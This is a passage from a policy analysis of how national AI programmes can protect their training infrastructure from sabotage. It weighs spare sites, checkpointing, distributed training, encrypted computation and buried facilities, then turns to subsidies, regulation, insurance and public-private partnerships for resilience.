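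The savings from several defences cannot simply be added together. Once the spare transformer is in storage, a second grid connection can save at most the remaining 1.4 months. A finished defence may also discourage the attack altogether, which would make it worth more than the formula suggests. Near the end of a race, a month may be worth far more than the billion dollars the programme spends. This strengthens the case for defences that cost only money, but not for those that take time, because the time they use becomes more valuable too.

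### Spare sites

Suppose a programme needs capacity *K* and spreads it equally over *n* sites. If it wants to keep its full output after losing any one of them, the other *n* − 1 must supply all of *K*, so each site needs K / (n − 1):

total capacity = K × n / (n − 1)

To keep full capacity after losing one site, a programme needs 100 per cent extra capacity if it has two sites, 33 per cent if it has four and 11 per cent if it has ten. Yandex lost three sites in four days. Surviving the same loss with ten sites requires 10/7 of the capacity the programme needs, or 43 per cent extra.

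A programme needs more spare capacity when its sites are unequal in size, because it must be able to lose the largest one. In the invented programme, the largest site has 40 per cent of the capacity, so the programme would have to build 1 / 0.6 times what it needs, or 67 per cent extra. To withstand losing the substation that supplies 70 per cent of capacity, it would have to build more than three times what it needs. Giving each of the two sites on that substation its own would be far cheaper than buying that many chips.

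Spare capacity can run experiments or serve customers until an attack, as long as managers and contracts allow the programme to interrupt that work. The programme then loses the interrupted work rather than the full price of the chips. Small reserves are already normal. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an openly documented model with 65 billion weights on 60 groups of GPUs, with four more groups in reserve, about 7 per cent extra. Hardware failed almost every week, and the team replaced the faulty group and restarted from the latest checkpoint. A reserve of this size covers the failure of single machines but not the loss of a site.

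### How often to save

The earlier formula for time lost to interruptions left out the time spent saving checkpoints. If each save stops training for *C* minutes and the system saves after every *W* minutes of work, saving takes up about C/W of the time. Failures every *M* minutes on average waste a further W/(2M), half an interval each, as before. Together,

share of time lost ≈ C/W + W/(2M)

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal:

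best interval ≈ √(2CM), share of time lost ≈ √(2C/M)

The Young–Daly rule estimates how often a training run should save its progress to lose the least time to saving and repeated work. With a two-minute save and a failure every 186 minutes, the rate in Meta's Llama 3 run, the best interval between saves is 27 minutes and the loss is about 15 per cent. If failures become twice as frequent, the best interval falls to 19 minutes and the loss rises to about 21 per cent. A saboteur would have to quadruple the failure rate to double this loss. Time lost to restarts, however, rises in proportion to the failure rate, so a five-minute restart adds 2.7 per cent at the original rate and 5.4 per cent at double that rate.

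Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024) explain in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* that the rule assumes saves and restarts are short compared with the interval between saves. Failures also tend to cluster in time, so the rule is only approximate, though it works well in many cases. It stops working on very large systems. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. At about 100,000 GPUs, Meta's engineers expected a failure every 18 minutes and restarts of up to ten minutes, so no interval between saves could have made the run workable.

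Meta lost less than 15 per cent of its time when training Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time went on useful training. Saving mostly in the background can reduce the loss, because *C* then includes only the time during which training has to stop. If nine-tenths of a two-minute save happens in the background, the best interval between saves is under nine minutes and the loss is about 5 per cent.

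Beyond that point, speeding up restarts helps more than speeding up saves. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) gives an example in which a failure occurs every hour, each save pauses work for one second and a restart takes four minutes. The best interval between saves is 1.4 minutes. By the paper's formula, the system then loses about 5.4 minutes an hour, including four minutes for restarting.

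The rule also holds approximately for errors that are not noticed immediately, according to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), if the delay is short compared with the time between errors. Tampering that stays hidden for months does not meet that condition, but the weekly copies that guard against it are cheap. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up roughly 14 terabytes, at 14 bytes for each weight and its optimizer averages. At an assumed price of 20 dollars per terabyte a month, storing 26 weekly copies would cost about 7,300 dollars a month.

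### Training across distant sites

A method called DiLoCo lets sites share a single training run while communicating much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for *H* steps, then sends the change in its weights to be averaged with the changes from the other sites. A second optimizer applies the average, and every site continues from the new weights. If *H* is 100, the sites communicate a hundredth as often as they would if they exchanged updates after every step. In the original method, all sites still had to wait for the slowest one before each update.

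*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that does not wait for every group of chips. A central server collects changes to the model from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and carries on without the rest. The Google team trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens while simulating the breakdowns of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With eight groups, the system used 88 per cent of its capacity for useful work, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional run that could drop faulty chips. The two models scored 69.8 and 69.7 on text tests, and 58.6 and 59.4 on image tests.

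The team ran these experiments on thousands of real chips, not a million, and compared models with up to 9 billion weights. It simulated scattered chip failures rather than the destruction of a whole site. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes using the same method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The model's quality matched that of training at one site. Distance seems manageable at this scale, but frontier models are much larger.

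*AutoLoCo* (2026) tests a version of DiLoCo that adjusts how often the sites communicate, and reports a clearer penalty. On text the models had not trained on, the loss was 2.72 with exchanges at every step, 2.80 with DiLoCo and 2.78 with AutoLoCo, which used 73 exchanges instead of DiLoCo's 100. On the invented curve used earlier, where 1.60 of the loss is unavoidable, AutoLoCo's gap would equal wasting about 30 per cent of the computing power. That conversion is rough, and losses this high suggest a small model. Douillard and colleagues report that their method compares better with conventional training as models grow. For a frontier run, a planner should probably allow for anything from no penalty to losing a third of the computing power.

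Meta's approach keeps the exchange at every step but places each copy of the model within one building or part of a building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* measured recovery on 98,000 GPUs, where a failure stopped training for three minutes instead of ten. The engineers checked the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated. Meta's buildings are close together, so the method could help a run survive the loss of one building, but not an attack on the area's electricity supply.

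Loose coupling between sites also helps with recovery, because a programme can add borrowed machines in the middle of a run. The Google team tested this with a model of 2 billion weights, doubling the normal capacity for half of the computation. DiLoCo finished in 25 per cent less time, while conventional training saved no time because adding machines took so long. The team also combined two generations of chips and kept all of them busy. Waiting for the slowest would have wasted 16 per cent of the capacity. A programme could therefore keep its older chips as a reserve instead of selling them.

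### Encrypting the computation

Confidential computing is a hardware feature that encrypts data whenever it leaves a processor's package, so someone who controls the host machine or taps a cable can't read the data or change it unnoticed. The hardware also issues a signed record of the software it has loaded. This protects a laboratory from a disloyal administrator at its cloud provider, but not from poisoned data or from an employee who is allowed to change the training code.

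In an early study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average with trusted execution environments (TEEs) as without them, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an old and fairly small language model. The GPUs passed gradients around a ring in many small pieces, each of which the sender had to encrypt and the receiver had to check. Sending fewer, larger pieces reduced the slowdown for GPT-2-XL to about three times.

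*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports much smaller penalties on eight newer GPUs in one machine. Training took 13 per cent longer for a conventional model with 41 billion weights and 11 per cent longer for a model of about 43 billion that uses only part of its network at a time. Lower-precision arithmetic raised the conventional model's penalty to 24 per cent, because the calculations became faster and communication took up more of each step. The penalty for running a finished model was 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software, but 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured penalties of 4 to 8 per cent on an earlier generation of GPUs.

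Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a low penalty, although they did compare runs on the same machine with the protection on and off. They did not measure training across several machines, which a frontier run needs. Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network, so the data takes a slower route through the main processor. The penalty for a large run could therefore be far above 13 per cent. A new hardware standard may allow direct transfers, but Asad and Grunseid's system did not yet support it.

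Confidential mode also disables detailed timing and profiling of the GPUs to prevent information leaks. Engineers use these tools to find slow or faulty chips, so encryption that hinders tampering can also make ordinary faults harder to diagnose. A programme could reasonably encrypt inference now and wait for multi-machine measurements before encrypting pre-training.

### Restricting what researchers can do

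Stricter access controls also slow work, but there is no comparable public measurement of how much. A programme can make its own estimate. If extra logins and approvals take each researcher 20 minutes of an eight-hour day, the direct loss is about 4 per cent of working time. Waiting for approval can cause a larger loss. A team that normally completes an experiment every five days will complete about 9 per cent fewer if it has to wait half a day for approval each time. The loss would be much smaller if approval took an hour.

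Managers could measure how much new controls slow research by introducing them for half of the teams, chosen at random, and comparing how many experiments each half completes over two months. They can also limit two-person approval to changes that enter the main training run or the shared code. Small experiments on isolated machines could continue under lighter rules, as long as nothing from them enters the main run unchecked.

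### Whether a protected site would cost hundreds of billions

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, claims that burying a data centre would push total spending on the project into "the several hundreds of billions" of dollars. This figure covers the whole project, including the chips, not just the protection. The paper gives no calculation or source for it, and there seems to be no public independent estimate of what a buried AI site on this scale would cost.

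A rough calculation shows what the claim requires. Suppose a site above ground costs 100 billion dollars, with 60 billion for chips and 40 billion for buildings, power and cooling. If burial raised the cost of everything except the chips by the factor of three to five that Hendrycks and colleagues give for construction time, then

total cost = 60 + (3 to 5) × 40 = 180 to 260 billion dollars

So the claim is plausible for a site that would cost 100 billion dollars or more on the surface. On the same assumptions, a site that would cost 20 billion on the surface would cost only 36 to 52 billion underground. The result depends heavily on the multiplier, which could be much lower for a disused mine that already has access tunnels.

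In this example, burial adds at least 80 billion dollars. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year of an attack that destroys the surface site, or about 23 per cent over five years. Avoiding the loss of a 100-billion-dollar site is then worth about 23 billion. If rebuilding takes 18 months, the remaining 57 billion is worth spending only if a month of delay costs the country at least

57 / (0.23 × 18) ≈ 14 billion dollars

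A government might accept that price if it expects AI to decide the balance of power, but probably not if it expects a gradual commercial race. The construction time might discourage it in either case. If a surface site takes 18 months to build, the buried one takes four and a half to seven and a half years, and the programme needs somewhere to train in the meantime.

Burying only what the programme needs to restart would be cheaper. On the same assumptions, an underground reserve with a twentieth of the capacity would cost 9 to 13 billion dollars. It could keep the most important work going, though a full-scale run would have to wait for repairs.

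### Defences that pay for themselves

Many defences against sabotage also reduce losses from ordinary faults. A programme should adopt these first because they are useful even if no attack comes.

| Measure | Benefit without an attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Background checkpoints and fast restarts | Less training lost to breakdowns | Engineering time and storage |
| Fault-tolerant training | More useful work from very large runs | Engineering time, perhaps some model quality |
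| Spare machines and transformers | Faster repairs | Purchase and storage |
| Monitoring and repeated calculations | Earlier discovery of faulty chips | Little for monitoring, more machine time for repeats |
| Encrypted training | None for reliability, though customers may value it | 10–13 per cent longer on eight GPUs, unknown on thousands |
| Burial and air defence | Very little | Billions of dollars, and years of delay for burial |

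The value of a measure that guards against both sabotage and ordinary failures depends on scale. Meta's fault-tolerant training nearly doubled the useful time on about 100,000 GPUs, but at 32,000 GPUs the conventional method lost only 3 to 5 per cent of the time. A smaller programme would therefore need the threat of sabotage to justify adopting fault-tolerant training.

Monitoring takes few resources at any size. Meta's fault-finding system usually uses less than a megabyte of ordinary memory per GPU and does not slow training. Engineers tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and it identified the right server in 97.8 per cent of cases. Meta also built a tool that repeats the same training steps on different servers and compares the results to find machines that occasionally return wrong numbers. In the 32,000-GPU run, numerical errors had caused 37 interruptions, which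 engineers traced to seven servers after investigations lasting from hours to days. The same comparison could expose a tampered-with server, unless the tampering stayed inactive during the test.

Reserves bought for ordinary reliability are usually too small for an attack, because ordinary faults rarely disable many machines at once. But they do reduce the extra cost of preparing for an attack. For example, a laboratory that already practises restarting from backups can rehearse the loss of a whole site without building a new system. Defences that help only against an attacker, such as burying facilities, have to be justified by an estimate of the danger.

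### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper published in July, that resilience can help a country win the AI competition. He divides this competition into five races: developing AGI, adopting AI in the economy, applying it to military power, dominating the global market for it, and avoiding a disaster caused by neglecting safety. The winner of the development race receives its benefits over time, minus losses from accidents, misuse and social disruption. In the long run, the country with the largest net benefit leads.

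According to Jackson, neither the American AI Action Plan nor China's current five-year plan treats managing these risks as a source of national advantage. He illustrates what they may be missing with a runner-up that obtains advanced AI later but has costs 5 per cent lower than the winner's. In his two middle scenarios, where costs are slightly below or slightly above the benefits, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. It may also have learned from the winner's mistakes.

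Jackson's illustration has no units, but a formula shows what it depends on. Let *b* be the monthly benefit of advanced AI, *c* the winner's monthly cost and *h* the runner-up's delay in months. The totals become equal after

t = h × (b − 0.95c) / (0.05c)

With a benefit of 10, damage of 9 and a delay of 12 months, the runner-up catches up after about 39 months. If the damage is only 2, catching up takes 81 years. A small advantage in resilience therefore matters when AI does nearly as much damage as good, but hardly matters when the benefits are much larger. Jackson accepts that resilience is less critical in the more favourable scenarios.

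His paper concerns damage from AI itself, not sabotage by a rival. Some of his recommendations help with both, such as keeping ways to run essential services without AI, diagnosing incidents quickly, and being able to shut down one customer's system without closing the whole data centre. But his argument depends on losses being frequent, so that the more resilient country gains a little every month. A preventive attack may never happen, so his reasoning supports measures that serve both purposes better than it supports burying a data centre.

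### When protection costs the lead

The opposite worry is that a cautious country will lose the race before its resilience pays off. The runner-up in Jackson's model catches up because the winner's monthly benefit stays constant, but in an intelligence recursion it might never catch up. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the leader's advantage could then last for years or indefinitely, and that states may accept greater risks to gain it.

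Suppose a race lasts 36 months and a set of defences slows the programme by 10 per cent, or 3.6 months in all. Without them there is a 30 per cent chance of an attack that costs 12 months, which also averages 3.6. The defences seem to make no difference, but their effect on the lead depends on its size:

| Initial lead over the rival | Chance of still leading with the defences | Chance of still leading without them |
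|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 70% |
| 3 months | 0% | 70% |

A programme with a comfortable lead can give up some speed for safety, but one that is barely ahead may lose its lead by doing so. This assumes that the defences always work and that the rival does not slow down in the same way. If both sides adopt similar protections, the leader stays ahead and both become harder to sabotage, although neither can be sure that the other will do the same.

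A programme with a narrow lead should prefer defences that cost money but don't slow it down, such as spare transformers, off-site backups and background checkpoints. Frelinger and Mueller hope that resilience need not slow progress, which is realistic for these measures but not for encrypting an entire training run or moving it underground.

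## Getting private firms to pay for resilience

A spare transformer can be worth its price to a country but not to the company that would have to buy it. If a rival state delays a laboratory by eight months, the laboratory loses revenue and perhaps market position. The country may also lose a strategic lead, but that loss doesn't appear in the laboratory's accounts. Economists call a cost that falls on others an externality. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), externalities may lead private firms to spend less on cybersecurity than is best for society, even when the firms act rationally.

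### Why a firm spends too little

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend on protection. Let *v* be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no protection, *z* its extra spending, and α a measure of how much protection each dollar buys. *L* is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all. In one version of the model, spending *z* reduces the attacker's chance of success to v/(αz + 1), so each further million helps less than the one before. The firm should stop when its last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

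vαL / (αz + 1)² = 1, so best z = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

Suppose that *v* is 0.1, α is 0.01 per million dollars, and an attack is certain. A firm that would lose 10 billion dollars if the attack succeeded should spend about 216 million on protection. If the country would lose 100 billion, it would be best to spend 900 million. Spending 216 million leaves the attacker a 3.2 per cent chance of success, compared with 1 per cent at 900 million. The extra 684 million would cut the country's expected loss by about 2.2 billion, but the firm's own expected loss by only 216 million.

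The size of the gap depends first on how much of the national loss the firm bears. Because of the square root, a tenfold difference in losses produces only about a fourfold difference in spending. It also depends heavily on how much protection the money buys:

| Protection bought per $1 million (α) | Best spending for the firm | Best spending for the country |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (cheap, effective measures) | $90 million | $306 million |
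| 0.01 | $216 million | $900 million |
| 0.001 (expensive measures) | nothing | $2,162 million |

The firm will therefore buy some backups and spare parts without prompting, but may spend nothing on the expensive defences that only a state's attack would justify. Doubt about the threat also reduces spending. If the chance of an attack is one in five instead of certain, the firm's best spending at the middle value of α falls to 41 million dollars and the country's to 347 million. If the chance is one in ten, the firm spends nothing.

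Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average outcomes, whereas a government might pay extra to avoid a disaster. It assumes that even the first dollar buys some protection, although half a transformer is useless. It also assumes that the attacker does not respond to the defence. Gordon and Loeb are often cited for finding that a firm should spend at most 37 per cent of its expected loss, or 25 per cent in the version used here. Officials should not treat either figure as a limit on what a country should spend. The model is more useful for showing why the right amount differs between a firm and a country.

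Competition makes the problem worse. A public-spirited firm that spent the full 900 million dollars would be 468 million worse off than a rival that spent 216 million, and the rival could put the money it saved into chips. Customers would have trouble rewarding the safer firm because they can't easily tell which one it is.

Firms also spend less on resilience when they hope for a government rescue. If the firm in the example expects the government to cover half its loss, its optimal spending falls from 216 million dollars to 124 million. A government that regards a laboratory as vital to national security will struggle to convince the owners that it would let the laboratory fail.

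Some incentives push firms to invest more in resilience. Jackson argues that resilience can give a firm a competitive advantage, although he is writing about accidents and misuse of AI. Theoretical work on targeted attacks finds that firms may even spend too much, because each tries to make itself a harder target than its neighbour. This would do little to reassure a government whose rival only wants to delay the national programme and will attack whichever laboratory is easiest.

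### Comparing the instruments

A government can order firms to protect themselves, pay them to do it, make them bear more of the loss, or do part of the work itself.

| Instrument | Who pays | What the government can verify | How a firm can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | The firm, and its customers if it can raise prices | Whether the required controls exist | Classify its sites as outside the rules, or comply only on paper |
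| Conditions in government contracts | Taxpayers, through higher prices | Controls on the systems used for the contract | Build one secure system for the government and leave the rest unchanged |
| Shared funding | Taxpayers and the firm | Purchases and installation | Claim for work it would have done anyway |
| Tax relief | Taxpayers | Spending, but not its usefulness | Relabel ordinary costs as security |
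| Permits or power tied to security | The firm | The design, before construction | Let standards slip later, or build abroad |
| Liability | The firm, up to what it is worth | Negligence, after the harm | Put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets |
| Insurance | The firm, through premiums | Whatever the insurer inspects | Give optimistic answers, or buy less cover |
| Threat intelligence and staff vetting | Mostly taxpayers | Whether the firm takes part | Receive warnings without acting on them |

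Tax relief looks painless but buys little. If the government refunds a share *s* of all security spending, the firm's best choice becomes

best z = (√(vαL / (1 − s)) − 1) / α

A 25 per cent credit raises the firm's security spending from 216 million dollars to 265 million. The government pays 66 million to obtain 49 million of extra security, because most of the credit goes to spending the firm would have done anyway. The country still benefits, because its expected loss falls by about 420 million. But to raise the firm's spending to 900 million, the government would have to refund 90 per cent of it.

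Liability can't fully solve the problem, because courts can't make a firm pay for a national loss larger than its own worth. The firm in the example is worth 50 billion dollars and could not pay for a loss of 100 billion, so it would spend only 607 million on protection. Hardly anyone would have grounds to sue over delay, either. Citizens would have no claim for their country's lost lead in AI, though a customer harmed by a tampered model might have one.

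A standard can require the full 900 million dollars of protection at little cost to the treasury, but inspectors need something to check. Lawfare's *Cybersecurity Regulation*, which discusses the US Transportation Security Administration's rules for pipelines, notes that nobody can yet measure cybersecurity outcomes. Regulators therefore check whether firms have controls in place, such as separated networks, and hope that the controls work.

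Recovery time is a partial exception. An inspector can ask a company to rebuild a working system from its backups and time the result. An article on data-centre security published by Mondaq reports that regulators now expect operators to set recovery targets for critical services, and that operators can estimate these targets only by measuring and rehearsing the switch to backups. A rule based on rehearsed recovery would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than a list of controls. But it would not cover the months in which an attack goes unnoticed.

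### What happened in the electricity industry

The American electricity grid is the longest-running example of mandatory security rules for privately owned infrastructure. An industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), drafts the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. *Regulating Cybersecurity* describes this as an unusual model because industry, not federal regulators, has the central role in both designing and enforcing the rules.

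The early standards applied only to sites that utilities identified as critical. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer told the industry that only 29 per cent of the companies that own or run power stations had identified any critical assets. Later versions replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria. A rule for AI sites could avoid this mistake by using a threshold that outsiders can check, such as electrical capacity, although some owners would then split a campus into parts that each fall below it.

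Utilities comply partly because they can usually recover the cost. The Federal Power Act (govinfo) requires FERC to let owners of transmission lines recover all prudent costs of meeting mandatory reliability standards. Their customers pay through regulated charges and generally can't switch to a less protected grid. But the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that utilities in New England could not recover costs they had already incurred in complying with the security standards, according to RTO Insider's *Section 219*.

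The standards seem to have improved security but added bureaucracy. *How can we effectively regulate grid security?* says they have made the grid much more secure, but warns that growing problems may lead people to think the standards do more harm than good. Penalties have been modest. In 2019 a utility that the press identified as Duke Energy agreed to pay 10 million dollars, about 0.04 per cent of a year's revenue, for 127 violations.

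Congress also told FERC to reward utilities for doing more than the minimum on cybersecurity. Under the resulting 2023 rule, described in FERC's *Cybersecurity Incentives*, a utility can treat voluntary cybersecurity spending as an investment and earn a return on it for up to five years. For a security technology, the reward ends early if the measure becomes mandatory. No utility had applied by September 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *Why Haven't FERC Cybersecurity Incentives Incentivized Cybersecurity Investments by Electric Utilities?* (2024).

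The likely reasons are mostly about money. Suppose a utility spends 3 million dollars, writes it off evenly over five years and earns 10 per cent a year on the remaining balance. The reward comes to

0.10 × (3 + 2.4 + 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.6) = 0.9 million dollars

To get the benefit, a utility has to make a complex filing that others can contest, and Morgan Lewis points out that the legal fees could exceed what the benefit is worth. The rule approved only two kinds of investment in advance: network monitoring and membership of a federal information-sharing programme. It also excluded spending tied to sales of power at market prices, unless the seller adopted the accounting of a regulated utility. AI companies are more like those sellers than a local grid monopoly. They have no captive customers, so recovering costs through regulated prices would not work for them without a new source of money.

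*An Improvised Patchwork* compares American security partnerships across several industries, drawing on interviews with more than 40 policymakers and senior managers. The main predictors of success were the nature of the threat to firms' own operations and the pressure from regulators. AI laboratories have commercial reasons to prepare mainly for ordinary outages, so a partnership against sabotage will probably need regulatory pressure.

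### Paying carriers to replace Chinese equipment

In 2020 the US Congress required smaller telephone and internet carriers that received federal support to remove equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and created a fund to reimburse them. Small rural carriers had little commercial reason to protect their networks against foreign spying and disruption, so the government paid for that protection.

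Carriers first estimated the cost at about 1.8 billion dollars, and Congress provided 1.9 billion. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) examined detailed applications in 2022, it found 4.98 billion dollars of eligible costs. It could promise the carriers with the highest priority only about 39.5 per cent of what they needed. Some carriers said they could not finish the work, or might have to close parts of their networks. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the remaining 3.08 billion dollars and repay it from a sale of radio spectrum.

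The FCC could verify what it was paying for, because inspectors can compare invoices with equipment and confirm that a particular radio has been removed. An AI programme could use the same method for transformers, pumps and backup systems, but not for something as vague as a "secure training process". The FCC programme also shows the danger of ordering firms to act before anyone knows the full cost. For more than two years, some carriers were legally required to replace suspect equipment but had less than half the money to do it, so the equipment stayed in use.

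Cost estimates for protecting AI sites could be just as inaccurate, because few companies have done this work. A government might pay to protect two or three sites and publish the costs before setting a deadline for the rest.

### Insurance and attacks by states

In principle, insurance could spread the cost of an attack and reward firms that prepare. *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) quotes the US Department of Homeland Security, which hoped insurers would encourage good practice by basing premiums on how well customers protect themselves. This is reasonable for common crimes, because insurers can learn from thousands of claims. But they have almost no claims to learn from for state sabotage of an AI programme, and one attack could hit many customers at once.

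Insurers therefore exclude much of the risk. Property policies commonly exclude war, so the owner would usually have to pay for damage like that in the Gulf unless it had bought special cover. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises owners to check these exclusions before an incident, including the standard of proof for deciding who was responsible.

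The wording of a war exclusion can decide whether an insurer pays for a state-backed cyberattack. After the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blamed on Russia, spread around the world in 2017, the drug company Merck claimed about 1.4 billion dollars from its property insurers. The insurers argued that an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts applied. A New Jersey appeals court disagreed in 2023, and the remaining insurers settled. Newer exclusions explicitly name state-backed cyberattacks, which gives victims a reason not to help prove that a foreign government was responsible, because they may lose their payout.

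Terrorism insurance shows how a state can restore a market that private insurers have left. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than 30 billion dollars, and many then stopped covering terrorism. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 obliged commercial insurers to offer the cover again and promised that the government would share large losses. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, once losses across the industry exceed 200 million dollars and up to an annual cap of 100 billion. For an insurer with 2 billion dollars in premiums and 5 billion in terrorism losses,

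government's share = 0.8 × (5 − 0.2 × 2) = 3.68 billion dollars

The government can later recover some or all of this through surcharges on policyholders. In 2019 Congress extended the programme to the end of 2027. The broker Marsh has typically found that about 60 per cent of its American clients buy the cover. The Treasury has never certified an attack under the Act, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. The programme has therefore supported a market without paying a claim, but nobody knows how well it would work after a very large loss.

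The Act does less to make buildings safer, because the government charges insurers nothing in advance for its promise and the Act does not tie that promise to how well a building is protected. A similar scheme for AI infrastructure could cover only companies that had passed a recovery test, and charge more for sites that share a substation or a supplier.

The existing Act is a poor fit for covert sabotage because it covers acts meant to coerce the public or influence the government, and a rival that secretly spoils a training run may intend neither. Insurance also can't make up for lost time. A payout could help a company rebuild, but a programme that had to wait a year for replacement chips would still lose that year.

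### What the law requires now

US federal rules for data centres mostly concern foreign access. The law firm WilmerHale lists government review of foreign investment and of property near military sites, restrictions on access to sensitive data, and controls on who may use advanced chips. An executive order may also restrict some foreign equipment for the high-voltage grid. WilmerHale recommends protecting exposed cooling equipment, finding alternative suppliers and keeping critical spares, but presents these as sensible steps, not federal requirements.

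An executive order of January 2025 required companies that wanted to build AI data centres on federal sites to submit security proposals. President Trump revoked it that July, and his AI Action Plan offers federal land without such a condition, according to *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025). The plan mentions high-security standards only for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies. California has filled a small part of the gap with its law on frontier AI. Since January 2026, the law has required the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, and to follow what they publish, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

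Defence contracts go further, as many suppliers must now pass an outside assessment instead of giving their own assurances. The Pentagon began to write this requirement, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, into new contracts in November 2025. Relying on suppliers' assurances had led to disputes. In 2025 the defence company Raytheon and a business it had sold paid 8.4 million dollars to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met the security requirements of its contracts. But even a strict certificate covers only the systems that handle the government's information, so a laboratory could obtain one without changing the security of its main training run.

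Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The designation gives operators more government support in a crisis but does not by itself impose security duties. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, covers data centres of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs them only for its own use. Operators would have to manage risks and report serious incidents, with an initial report within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72. Fines could reach 17 million pounds or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Britain has no comparable statute for developers of frontier models.

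The European Union imposes the broadest duties. Its NIS2 directive requires data-centre and cloud providers to report significant incidents and manage security risks, which includes protecting both their computer systems and the systems' physical surroundings. According to an article on Mondaq, operators can't use a lease to shift responsibility for power and cooling onto their tenants. But the directive's recitals exclude data centres that a company runs only for its own use, so an AI developer that owns its training site may escape duties that would apply if it rented the same building.

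The EU's AI Act covers part of that gap. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of 50 billion dollars, the maximum fine would be 1.5 billion dollars. In the earlier example, full protection left the firm 468 million dollars worse off, so complying would save it money only if the chance of such a fine exceeded about 31 per cent. The Act's effect also depends heavily on how "adequate" is interpreted, because a defence that is adequate against criminals may be useless against the intelligence service of a large state.

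### Partnerships between laboratories and government

Gekker and colleagues think market forces cannot produce the highest level of protection. They expect laboratories to use their own money to reach RAND's security level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three years. Level 5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. Each further layer costs a laboratory more, while most of the benefit goes to the country.

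One proposal describes five kinds of partnership between the government and AI companies. The government could provide secure computing sites, share its knowledge of attackers, pay for long-term research, set standards, or subsidise protection directly. It would start with the Department of Energy, because the department's national laboratories already guard nuclear materials and secrets. A company might train its most sensitive models at such a site while keeping its ordinary business elsewhere. Pilot schemes could test new rules on a few companies before the government applied them to all.

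Some government help would be hard for firms to buy elsewhere. Government investigators can examine an applicant's finances, foreign contacts and travel far more thoroughly than a commercial background check can. Gekker and colleagues propose adapting security clearances for laboratory staff, perhaps using only selected checks for people who don't handle classified information. They cite North Korean workers who used stolen identities to get American technology jobs, and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for China's benefit. Clearances would also let laboratories receive classified warnings, but they would probably be slow to obtain and could shut out foreign researchers, on whom many laboratories depend.

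The agenda suggests sharing the costs through public money for common facilities, tax incentives, and purchasing commitments that depend on a verified security level. Baseline rules for every laboratory would stop any one of them from undercutting the others. Firms that did more would be rewarded with a safe harbour, which is legal protection for following verified good practice. Independent auditors, possibly under a joint government-industry board, would check the results.

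Timing is a weakness of the plan. The successful partnerships RAND has studied often have contracts longer than twenty years, which suits a laboratory building or a power line but not chips that may be outdated in five. A five-year route to level 5 may end after the most dangerous part of the race. Because the levels concern theft, a partnership that pays only for level 5 might not shorten recovery time. The agenda discloses that these partnerships could also bring more business to Irregular, its lead author's employer. Governments can limit this conflict of interest by letting several suppliers compete and paying for tested results.

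### Subsidies for rich firms and advantages for large ones

Taxpayers may reasonably ask why they should pay to protect some of the richest companies in the world. Lee notes that Meta pledged 60 to 65 billion dollars for AI in 2025, and that the backers of the Stargate project pledged 500 billion. The 684 million dollars in the earlier example is about 1 per cent of Meta's pledge. Such companies can afford protection without a subsidy but lack a reason to buy it. A rule that applies to every competitor can give them that reason at much lower public cost.

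The case for public money is stronger where the state gets something that a company would never provide for itself, such as counterintelligence, staff vetting, or computing capacity that sits idle until an attack. The government can also ask for something in return, such as first call on that capacity in an emergency, repayment if the company prospers, or access for smaller laboratories. It should pay only for work beyond the mandatory minimum, since otherwise most of the money may go to things the company would have done anyway.

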